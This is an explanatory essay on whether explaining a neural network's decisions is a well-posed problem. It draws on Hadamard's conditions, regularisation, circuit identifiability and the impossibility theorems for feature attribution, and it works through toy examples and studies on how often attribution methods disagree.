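# Is explaining a neural network's decision a well-posed problem?

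## What would make an explanation problem well-posed?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does well on examples. Networks built this way read medical scans, translate documents and write software, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. People who rely on a network's output therefore often want an explanation of it, such as which part of the scan led to the diagnosis or which internal computation produced the answer.

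Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a neural network's decisions, and the results often conflict. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some of the methods may be poor, or the question, as people usually put it, may have no single answer. If it has no single answer, a better method of the same sort will not help. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed.

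A problem is well-posed when a solution exists, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed this definition in 1902, according to a Brown University course page, while working on partial differential equations, which describe heat, waves and other quantities that vary over space and time. According to the catalogue description of Kabanikhin (2011), *Inverse and Ill-posed Problems Theory and Applications*, Hadamard commented when he introduced the concept that ill-posed problems are physically meaningless.

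Scientists still had to work on ill-posed problems, because inverse problems are often ill-posed. An inverse problem asks for a hidden cause or structure, given the observations it produces. The forward direction is usually easy. For example, physics predicts what an X-ray scanner will record from a patient's tissue, but the doctor has the recordings and needs to work out the tissue. Haltmeier and Nguyen (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems by Neural Networks*, write the general case as y = A(x) + ξ, where x is the unknown, A is the forward operator that turns causes into observations, ξ is noise and y is the data. Each of Hadamard's conditions can fail separately: two different values of x may produce the same y, some y may correspond to no x, and very different values of x may produce similar data, so that a small measurement error becomes a large error in the answer.

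Instability can be severe even when the answer is unique. Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Operator learning meets inverse problems*, give the example of electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements on its surface. Under the bound they cite, guaranteeing a conductivity error below ε requires a measurement error of roughly exp(−ε^(−1/β)), where β is a positive constant. With β = 1 and the other constants ignored, guaranteeing a conductivity error below 0.1 requires a measurement error of about 0.00005, and guaranteeing one below 0.05 requires about 0.000000002.

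### Two equations by hand

A pair of equations shows the same troubles on a small scale:

x₁ + x₂ = 2

x₁ + 1.001·x₂ = 2.001

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one gives 0.001·x₂ = 0.001, so the solution is (1, 1). Suppose 2.001 was a slightly wrong instrument reading, and the correct value is 2.002. The same subtraction then gives 0.001·x₂ = 0.002, and the solution becomes (0, 2). A change of 0.001 in the data changes each unknown by 1.

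Strictly speaking, this system passes Hadamard's test. Its solution depends continuously on the data, so a small enough change in the data will move the solution as little as anyone likes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill posed problems* nonetheless counts badly conditioned systems of linear equations as ill-posed. That looser usage is the helpful one for neural networks, because everything in a network is finite and what matters in practice is how far an answer moves when the data change by a realistic amount.

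If we drop the equation with 1.001 in it, the solution is no longer unique. The pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−5, 7) all satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 2, as do infinitely many others, and measuring the 2 to more decimal places would not help us choose among them. If we instead add a contradictory equation, x₁ + x₂ = 3, there is no solution.

The standard remedy is a regulariser: a penalty or constraint that makes a method prefer some solutions among those that fit. The best-known one bears the name of the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Write A for the table of coefficients, x for the pair of unknowns and y for the numbers on the right-hand side. Instead of solving Ax = y, one looks for the x that minimises

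||Ax − y||² + λ||x||²

Here ||Ax − y||² measures how badly x fits the data, ||x||² measures how large x is, and λ sets how much fit to give up for a smaller answer. With λ = 0.01, the original and altered data both give about (0.997, 0.998), and the two answers differ by less than 0.0003 in either coordinate. The penalty also gives a single answer when there is only one equation, (0.995, 0.995).

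This stability came from the assumption that the unknowns are small, not from the data. The smallest pair that sums to 2 is (1, 1), so if the truth is (0, 2), the method will return something close to (1, 1) every time and be wrong. If λ is reduced to a billionth, exact data from (0, 2) give about (0.004, 1.996), which is nearly right, but an error of 0.001 in the data again moves the answer by about 1. So the right λ depends on how accurate the data are. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, state the general rule, known as Bakushinsky's veto, that a method which does not use the size of the data error cannot guarantee that its answers approach the true solution of an ill-posed problem as the error shrinks.

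Haltmeier and Nguyen add that regularisation can enter an algorithm without its designer noticing, for instance when the designer chooses a grid or stops an optimisation early. Someone who saw only the output (1, 1) could not tell how much of it came from the equations and how much from the penalty.

### What there is to explain in a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, which are called activations. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude also contain attention heads, which move information from one word's position in the text to another's.

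Explanations of what a network does take several forms. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to one output. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which component feeds into which) that is said to produce a given behaviour. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept, often a direction in the space of possible activations. According to Barez and colleagues, an internal feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

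They caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers a language model toward or away from refusing requests, it may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Other, undiscovered structures may also affect refusal.

### If every weight is in the file, what is hidden?

An inverse problem needs something hidden, and it's not obvious that anything in a network is hidden. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input, record every activation, alter one of them and run it again. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), scientists can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations precisely and comprehensively, unlike those of a biological brain.

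Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network's decisions can already be explained. In one of their examples, a network sorts mammograms into four categories of breast-tissue density. Its classification of an image can be deduced from its weights and connections, the image's pixel values, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. On a long-established philosophical account, a deduction from laws and particular facts is an explanation, however long it is. In their view, people still lack understanding, which interpretation provides by turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

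I think the right response is to accept most of this.

The full listing meets Hadamard's conditions, including uniqueness. But someone who asks why a scan came back as "dense" wants a shorter explanation than a list of millions of weights. Any shorter explanation has to leave things out, and there are many ways to choose what to omit.

Complete access to a system does not settle which explanation of it is right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular data-analysis methods from neuroscience to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level and on which any experiment is possible. The methods found structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

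It helps to separate measurements from the claims people base on them. Computing a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes, is a forward problem with one answer. So is measuring how the output changes when a component is switched off. Inferring a claim about behaviour or mechanism from such measurements is an inverse problem. For example, suppose a function returns its input up to 1 and returns 1 for anything larger. At an input of 2 its gradient is exactly 0, but it would be false to claim that the input has no effect on the output, since lowering the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

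Experiments that intervene on a system leave a similar gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet permanent damage to the region causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate. The measured effect combines what the component did with how the rest of the system reacted, so more than one account of the component's job will fit it.

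*Position* (2026), an audit of interpretability papers, lists what researchers take for granted when they draw causal conclusions from activation patching, the practice of overwriting an activation and observing the output. They assume that the components they chose cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and that their metric tracks the property they care about. As with Tikhonov's penalty, the conclusion depends on assumptions that do not come from the measurement.

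Some work explicitly treats explanation as an inverse task. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes identifying the concept a neuron responds to as the inverse of machine learning. Training searches for a function that detects a given concept, whereas explaining a neuron starts with the function and searches for the concept.

### Explanation as a formal task

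*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the most useful general formulation. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, whose job is to answer questions about the network. An explanation task then has three ingredients:

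- μ, a distribution over queries. A query is one question about the network, such as what it would output if a given activation were changed. The distribution says which queries matter, and how much.
- E, the set of explanations allowed: all subgraphs of the network, for instance, or all linear classifiers that read its activations.
- D, a measure of the error between the true answer to a query and the answer an explanation gives.

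The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, answer given by e)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, ignoring differences agreed not to matter. This definition assumes a choice of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, and that a circuit for arithmetic prompts need not explain how the network handles poetry.

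The paper works through a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep some of the nodes and fix the others at 0. If the only query is what the network ordinarily outputs for each input, then keeping A alone, B alone, or both reproduces the network perfectly.

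We can add four queries about what the network outputs when an experimenter forces A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1. Forcing A cannot change the output of a circuit that doesn't contain A. When the experimenter forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the circuit containing only B still outputs a copy of the input. The table gives the risks when the input is 1 half the time and all five queries count equally.

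| Nodes kept | Risk, ordinary output only | Risk, with the four interventions added |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

With the interventions, one explanation remains. A preference for small circuits would not have narrowed the choice to one. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small, and swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the nodes alike can distinguish between these circuits. Preferring small circuits would also rule out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only one that answers every query.

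This is a case of overdetermination, where the explanation is not unique because several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, just as many solutions fit the single equation x₁ + x₂ = 2. Both leave several explanations tied for the lowest risk, but they call for different remedies. The paper recommends restricting E, as a regulariser does, for underspecification. It recommends richer queries for overdetermination, since the redundancy is really in the network and restricting E would only hide it. The useful interventions are easy to see in the toy network, but finding them in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, is an open problem.

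### Why the network alone does not decide

Identifiability depends on the queries as well as the network, since the toy network is identifiable for one set of queries and not for another. It also depends on how the network computes its output, even when the task stays the same. If the toy network is changed to output 1 only when both A and B are 1, it still copies its input to its output, so nobody could tell it from the original from outside. But fixing either node at 0 now forces the output to 0, so only the circuit with both nodes reproduces the ordinary output. The same queries, candidates and error measure that left three explanations tied in the original network therefore single out one in this network.

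Calling a network "unexplainable" without naming a task therefore conveys very little. A researcher can also force a unique explanation by admitting only a few candidates to E. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework does not prevent this, and recommends only that researchers report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. Discarding awkward queries does not help when at least one candidate answers every query exactly, because the set of perfect fits can shrink when queries are added but not when they are removed.

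Hadamard's conditions carry over with some adjustment. Existence should require that some explanation in E achieves an acceptably low risk, because a finite list of candidates always has a best member, even if that member is terrible. Uniqueness becomes identifiability. When it fails, the method should report the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the chosen evidence equally well. For the toy network, if the evidence is only ordinary outputs, that means reporting that either pathway suffices.

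Stability fits least neatly. It requires that a small change in the network, the input or the sample of queries should change the explanation only a little, which presupposes a way to measure how far apart two explanations are. D does not provide one, because it compares answers to queries, and two circuits with no components in common can give identical answers. Someone has to decide separately what counts as a small difference between circuits or between lists of scores. A task can also be identifiable but unstable. In the two-equation example with the original data, (1, 1) fits exactly, while (0, 2) misses by a squared error of one millionth. The solution is unique, but a little noise is enough to make (0, 2) fit better.

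### Four ways for an explanation to fail

When an explanation turns out to be unreliable, the cause matters, because the cures differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four.

Estimation error comes from limited data and chance, so a different sample of inputs or a different random seed gives a different result. The paper's own version of the salmon experiment ran 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights and tested many summaries of its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual significance threshold, as expected with so many tests. Larger samples and standard corrections deal with most such errors.

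The problem is misspecified when even the best explanation in E fits badly. More data cannot fix this, just as it cannot make a straight line follow a circle. The solution is to use a different class of explanations, and the lowest risk that any candidate in E achieves shows whether this is necessary. The long-running argument over whether networks represent concepts as linear directions is partly about how large that risk is.

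Non-identifiability persists even when the class contains excellent explanations and the data are unlimited, because several incompatible candidates still tie. Error bars alone do not help either. A method that always breaks the tie the same way will return the same circuit on every run, so its apparent precision will reflect the tie-breaking rule, just as Tikhonov's penalty kept returning (1, 1).

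The remaining failure is to measure one thing and claim another, as if someone calculated x₁ + x₂ precisely and reported it as x₁. This mistake is easy to make with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on the output passes through a given component. That effect has a unique value, but it does not establish that the mechanism resides in the component, since another component may be able to perform the same function.

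Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. A probe can recover the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, but this alone doesn't show that the model's layers compute a map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that the probe already accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in location when it reads the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before any layer has processed them. After the embeddings pass through layers with random weights, the probe still accounts for about 38 per cent at the last layer. The trained layers improve on the random ones by a modest but statistically clear margin, and only that margin is evidence about what the layers compute.

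## Do attributions determine how a network behaves?

Attributions are the usual way to explain a single decision. Credit software might report that an applicant's income raised their score by 12 points and their debts lowered it by 30. A heat map over an X-ray is also a list of attributions, with one number per pixel. Computing the attributions is a forward problem, but people usually want to learn something else from them, such as whether paying off the debts would get the applicant the loan, or whether the network responds to a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. Inferring these things from the attributions is an inverse problem.

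### Three formulas and one small function

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a network with output f and an input x made of p features, the score of feature j is the partial derivative

∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x

This is the rate of change when only feature j moves.

Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

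IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

SHAP computes Shapley values, which come from a 1953 proposal for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the features are the players. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature j switches. The score is the average change over all possible orders:

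SHAPⱼ = Σ_S w(S) · [f(S and j switched) − f(S switched)], where w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, and w(S) is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, switch before j. SHAP usually averages the result over many baselines from the training data.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂ has output 1 at the input (1, 1). Its partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², so its gradient there is (2, 1). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) averages these derivatives over the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The derivatives at those points are 2α² and α², so the attributions are 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley values instead switch the features from 0 to 1 one at a time, in both possible orders. The output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the last feature to switch gets the whole increase. Each feature is last in one of the two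 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already has its actual value, so there is no change in x₁ to credit.

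Every number in the table is a correct answer to a particular question. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. Integrated Gradients divides the increase in output among the inputs by following one path from the baseline, and Shapley values divide it by averaging over all the orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baseline values. A score can mislead when someone uses it to answer a different question. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets a score of zero, yet doubling x₁ would quadruple the output.

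*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials in which researchers concluded that some criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival because their Shapley values were close to zero.

Even "the Shapley value" can mean more than one thing, depending on how we define a feature's absence. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing absent features with reference values from averaging over the values they are likely to take given the present features. The two definitions agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose f returns x₁, and in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with both at +1 or −1 equally often. At the input (1, 1), replacement gives the scores (1, 0). Averaging gives (1/2, 1/2) because knowing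 x₂ reveals x₁, even though f doesn't depend on x₂.

### One attribution, opposite behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues prove how little some attributions guarantee about behaviour. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the function is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

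SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth functions. The plain gradient is not complete. In the example above, its scores add up to 3, but the output rose by only 1.

Now imagine a user who wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases near x. The user sees the attribution and nothing else, and applies some rule to choose between "rises" and "falls". Call "rises" the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", in the worst case over all the networks that rise. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", in the worst case over all the networks that fall. The theorem states that for every rule,

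specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip that ignores the network already reaches the limit, with 0.5 on both. The same bound holds for any other pair of behaviours near x, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it does not".

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks includes functions that behave in the stated way near x and are piecewise linear, or made of straight pieces, elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, compute piecewise linear functions, so all but very small ones meet this second assumption. Linear models don't meet it, and attributions do reveal how they behave.

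The proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. The user's question concerns f near x, but the average also depends on f far away, so changing f far away can produce any attribution at all. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with x = 0.1, a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a neighbourhood reaching 0.2 to either side of x. Two functions with straight pieces are enough to show the problem in that setting:

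- The first is f(z) = z for z above −0.1. To the left of −0.1 it continues as a line of slope 5.44.
- The second is f(z) = −z for z above −0.1. To the left of −0.1 it continues as a line of slope 4.43.

The first function equals 0.1 at x and averages −0.9 over the baseline, so its attribution is 1. The second equals −0.1 at x and averages −1.1, so its attribution is also 1, although one function rises throughout the neighbourhood and the other falls. Changing the left-hand slope of the first function from 5.44 to 0.51 reduces its attribution from 1 to 0 without changing the function in the neighbourhood. With more features, linearity allows the same adjustment for each feature separately.

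The theorem shows that two networks can share an attribution and still differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. This is stronger than showing that different networks can share an attribution, which is unsurprising because any summary loses information. Asking about a smaller neighbourhood does not help, because the baseline is still outside it. The gradient, however, does distinguish sensitive from insensitive outputs once the neighbourhood is small enough.

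The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce functions that plunge just outside the region of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine average performance. They start with the functions a·xⁿ − x, a simple family not contrived to fool the method, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. When n = 2, x = 1, and the baseline averages 0 and its square averages 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the true slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

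### What happened on trained networks

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed each network's attributions on 20 test examples.

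They tested two practical uses, recourse and detecting spurious features. For recourse, the question was whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. For spurious features, it was whether the output responds unusually strongly to a given feature. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its spread in either direction and recorded the network's output at 20 points. They then checked how well the attribution predicted those answers.

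SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. Three local methods did much better than chance on some of the tables: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input and reports the coefficients. But these three also failed in many cases, and on images every method was near chance.

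The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature. People read heat maps by region, and a small change to one pixel among hundreds rarely affects the output much. The results on tabular data are harder to dismiss because they came from ordinary networks with ordinary training. The methods with the most appealing mathematical guarantees did worst, and a user could not have predicted which datasets LIME would handle well.

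### Same predictions, different gradients

The functions in the theorem give different outputs on some inputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed that two classifiers can have different gradients even if they make identical predictions on every input.

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

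pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, where g can be any differentiable function.

For example, let the logit for "cat" be x₁ and the logit for "dog" be 0, so the predictions don't depend on x₂. Adding 100·x₂ to both logits changes the gradient of the cat logit from (1, 0) to (1, 100). A heat map of that gradient would show x₂ as a hundred times more important than x₁, even though the predictions still don't depend on x₂.

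There is a good reply, which follows from Srinivas and Fleuret's own analysis. The logarithm of the probability is

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

and g cancels between the two terms. In the example, at x₁ = 0, the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" is (1/2, 0) with or without the added function. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the matching point about the probabilities themselves: two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and the same gradients after softmax, but very different gradients before it. So the softmax shift is an argument against taking gradients of single logits, which a great deal of published work does. It is not an argument against gradients in general.

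Although logit gradients can be anything, they look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. When they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, to strengthen this implicit model, the gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory. Weakening it had the opposite effect. A heat map that outlines a cat may therefore reflect what the network has learned about cats in general, rather than what made it choose "cat" over "dog".

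Using log-probabilities does not remove every freedom either. Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree at infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000·(x₁ − x₂)) to the earlier function x₁²·x₂ never changes the output by more than 0.001. But at (1, 1) it changes the gradient from (2, 1) to (12, −9), and Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) change from (2/3, 1/3) to about (10.67, −9.67). The Shapley values change by at most 0.001, because they depend only on the outputs at four points. This ripple is artificial, but training on outputs alone does little to prevent similar ones.

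### Features that earn a score by cancelling noise

Scientists also use attributions to learn about the world, for instance to find out which genes matter for a disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that even a perfectly accurate description of the network can be misleading for this purpose.

One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose the normal level is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the excess over that predicts the disease. The best model then computes blood pressure − age/2 − 100, and the gradient gives age a score of −1/2. A doctor could easily read this as "risk falls with age", which is false. The model uses age only to remove an irrelevant part of the blood pressure reading.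 Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the idea with X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict and X₂ is independent of Y. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly and gives both features a weight of 1, even though X₂ on its own contains no information about Y. In their other example, X₁ is the target plus noise, and X₂ is only noise, correlated with the noise in X₁. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustration, and the correlation is 0.8, the best linear model gives X₂ about −1.01 times the weight it gives X₁.

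Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all assign importance to suppressors. Popular tests of whether an attribution is faithful don't detect this, because they typically delete a highly scored feature and check that the model's accuracy falls, which it does when the feature is a suppressor.

The methods describe the function correctly, since the model adds X₂ and changing X₂ alone changes the output. But they are wrong as evidence about the data, because X₂ is unrelated to Y. It may also be impossible to change X₂ alone. If X₂ physically influences X₁, raising X₂ by 1 lowers X₁ by 1 and the output stays the same.

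We cannot tell from the network's weights which reading is right. If X₁ and X₂ were independent features that each contributed to Y, the network could have the same weights of 1 and 1, and both features would be informative. An explanation task with queries about the data is therefore not identifiable from the network alone. For example, a high score for gender in a hiring model might mean that the model penalises women, or that it is correcting for gender's effect on another feature. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) argues that feature attributions alone cannot distinguish shortcut learning, where a model relies on a giveaway such as a watermark, from the use of a suppressor.

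Researchers can make progress by considering the data as well as the model. For linear models, they can report how each feature varies with the model's output instead of reporting the feature's weight. In the one-line example, the output equals Y, so X₁ gets a positive score and X₂ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a local linear approximation, as LIME does, and then uses the weights to describe how the features vary in the data. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images where the informative pixels are known, PatternLocal attributed importance to fewer irrelevant features than the other methods tested.

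### How often do the methods disagree?

With this many defensible definitions, we should expect methods to disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement at work. In a separate user study, 86 per cent of responses showed that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

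The disagreement varied widely. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). But when Krishna and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.001.

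On tabular data, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other. One would expect this from the formulas, since the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the methods that rely on random sampling until more samples no longer changed the result much, or with far more samples than usual.

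The problem persists in newer models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used attributions to rank language models' written explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. Across 10,880 examples, LIME and a variant of Integrated Gradients picked the same top explanation only about a fifth of the time. Training a model to give explanations that matched one method's attributions did not improve their match with the other's. This complicates efforts to train models to explain themselves honestly, since the training target depends on the attribution method.

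Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, applied five methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts by type of disease. They compared the 20 words that each method scored highest. The average overlap was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, which is equivalent to two lists sharing eight or nine words. They also report that the methods agree more in the categories where the model is more accurate, but they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, too few to establish a trend.

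Whether such figures are bad depends on what the user needs. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, which may be enough for a rough overview. But they ordered the features differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. An applicant who wants to know the main reason for a refusal would get a different answer from each method. According to the study, averaging the rankings does not solve this, because the result depends on how one puts the two sets of scores on a common scale.

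Attributions depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used SHAP to compare models that gave the same yes-or-no labels on the data, across 24 datasets. In 35 per cent of comparisons, the correlation between the models' feature rankings was below 0.5. In one case, two models both classed a defendant as high-risk, but SHAP attributed one model's decision mainly to prior convictions and the other's mainly to age. Models can agree on labels while computing quite different scores, so these results do not show one function receiving two explanations. The disagreement is still a problem for an auditor who treats the explanation as a fact about the defendant.

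Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods differ, asking which one is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right if nobody has said what the attribution is for. Once its purpose is specified, the question often has an answer. The experiments on recourse show this, since we can check whether raising the feature increases the output.

### Ask the network directly, or rebuild the scores

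Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the end task precisely, then resolving it by running the network. For example, one can find out whether the output responds to a feature by varying the feature and checking whether the output changes.

This method comes with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be. Suppose the user wants to detect any departure of at least 0.01 from an output of zero while a feature moves through a range of 0.05, and the slope is never more than 1. A function that reaches 0.01 must then be non-zero over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the range. Twenty random probes would all miss that stretch only about 1 per cent of the time. If the output is constant at zero, no probe will falsely detect a departure. Knowing the limit on steepness would not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the impossibility result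 also holds for functions with limited slopes.

The main drawback is that the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of features when several can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels under similar conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs of the network. That is feasible for a small network, but a watermark of a few hundred pixels would need too many runs without further assumptions. The user also needs a trustworthy limit on the slope, which is hard to get for a large network. And the result applies only to the question the user chose to test, so someone who doesn't yet know what to ask will still want some kind of summary.

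Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive and try to build a better summary. They prove that for smooth functions, any method that is complete and linear, and that gives zero to features the function ignores, must return the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds in a controlled way to changes in the function, the remainder is small whenever the function is nearly linear. Methods that meet all these conditions can therefore differ much from this formula only where the function curves.

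They keep linearity, drop the other axioms, and start from the simplest functions they can find. Such a function equals 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 everywhere else. First one decides how much credit each feature deserves for a single box. Any continuous function is close to a sum of many small boxes with different heights, so linearity then fixes the scores for the whole function. For two features that each range from 0 to 1, one natural choice for the boxes leads to

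score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output when x₁ keeps its actual value and the other feature varies over its whole range. The score of x₂ is the same with the roles swapped. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), this gives (1/2, 1/3), a fifth answer to add to the four in the table. The scores add up to 5/6 rather than 1, since the method no longer has to be complete.

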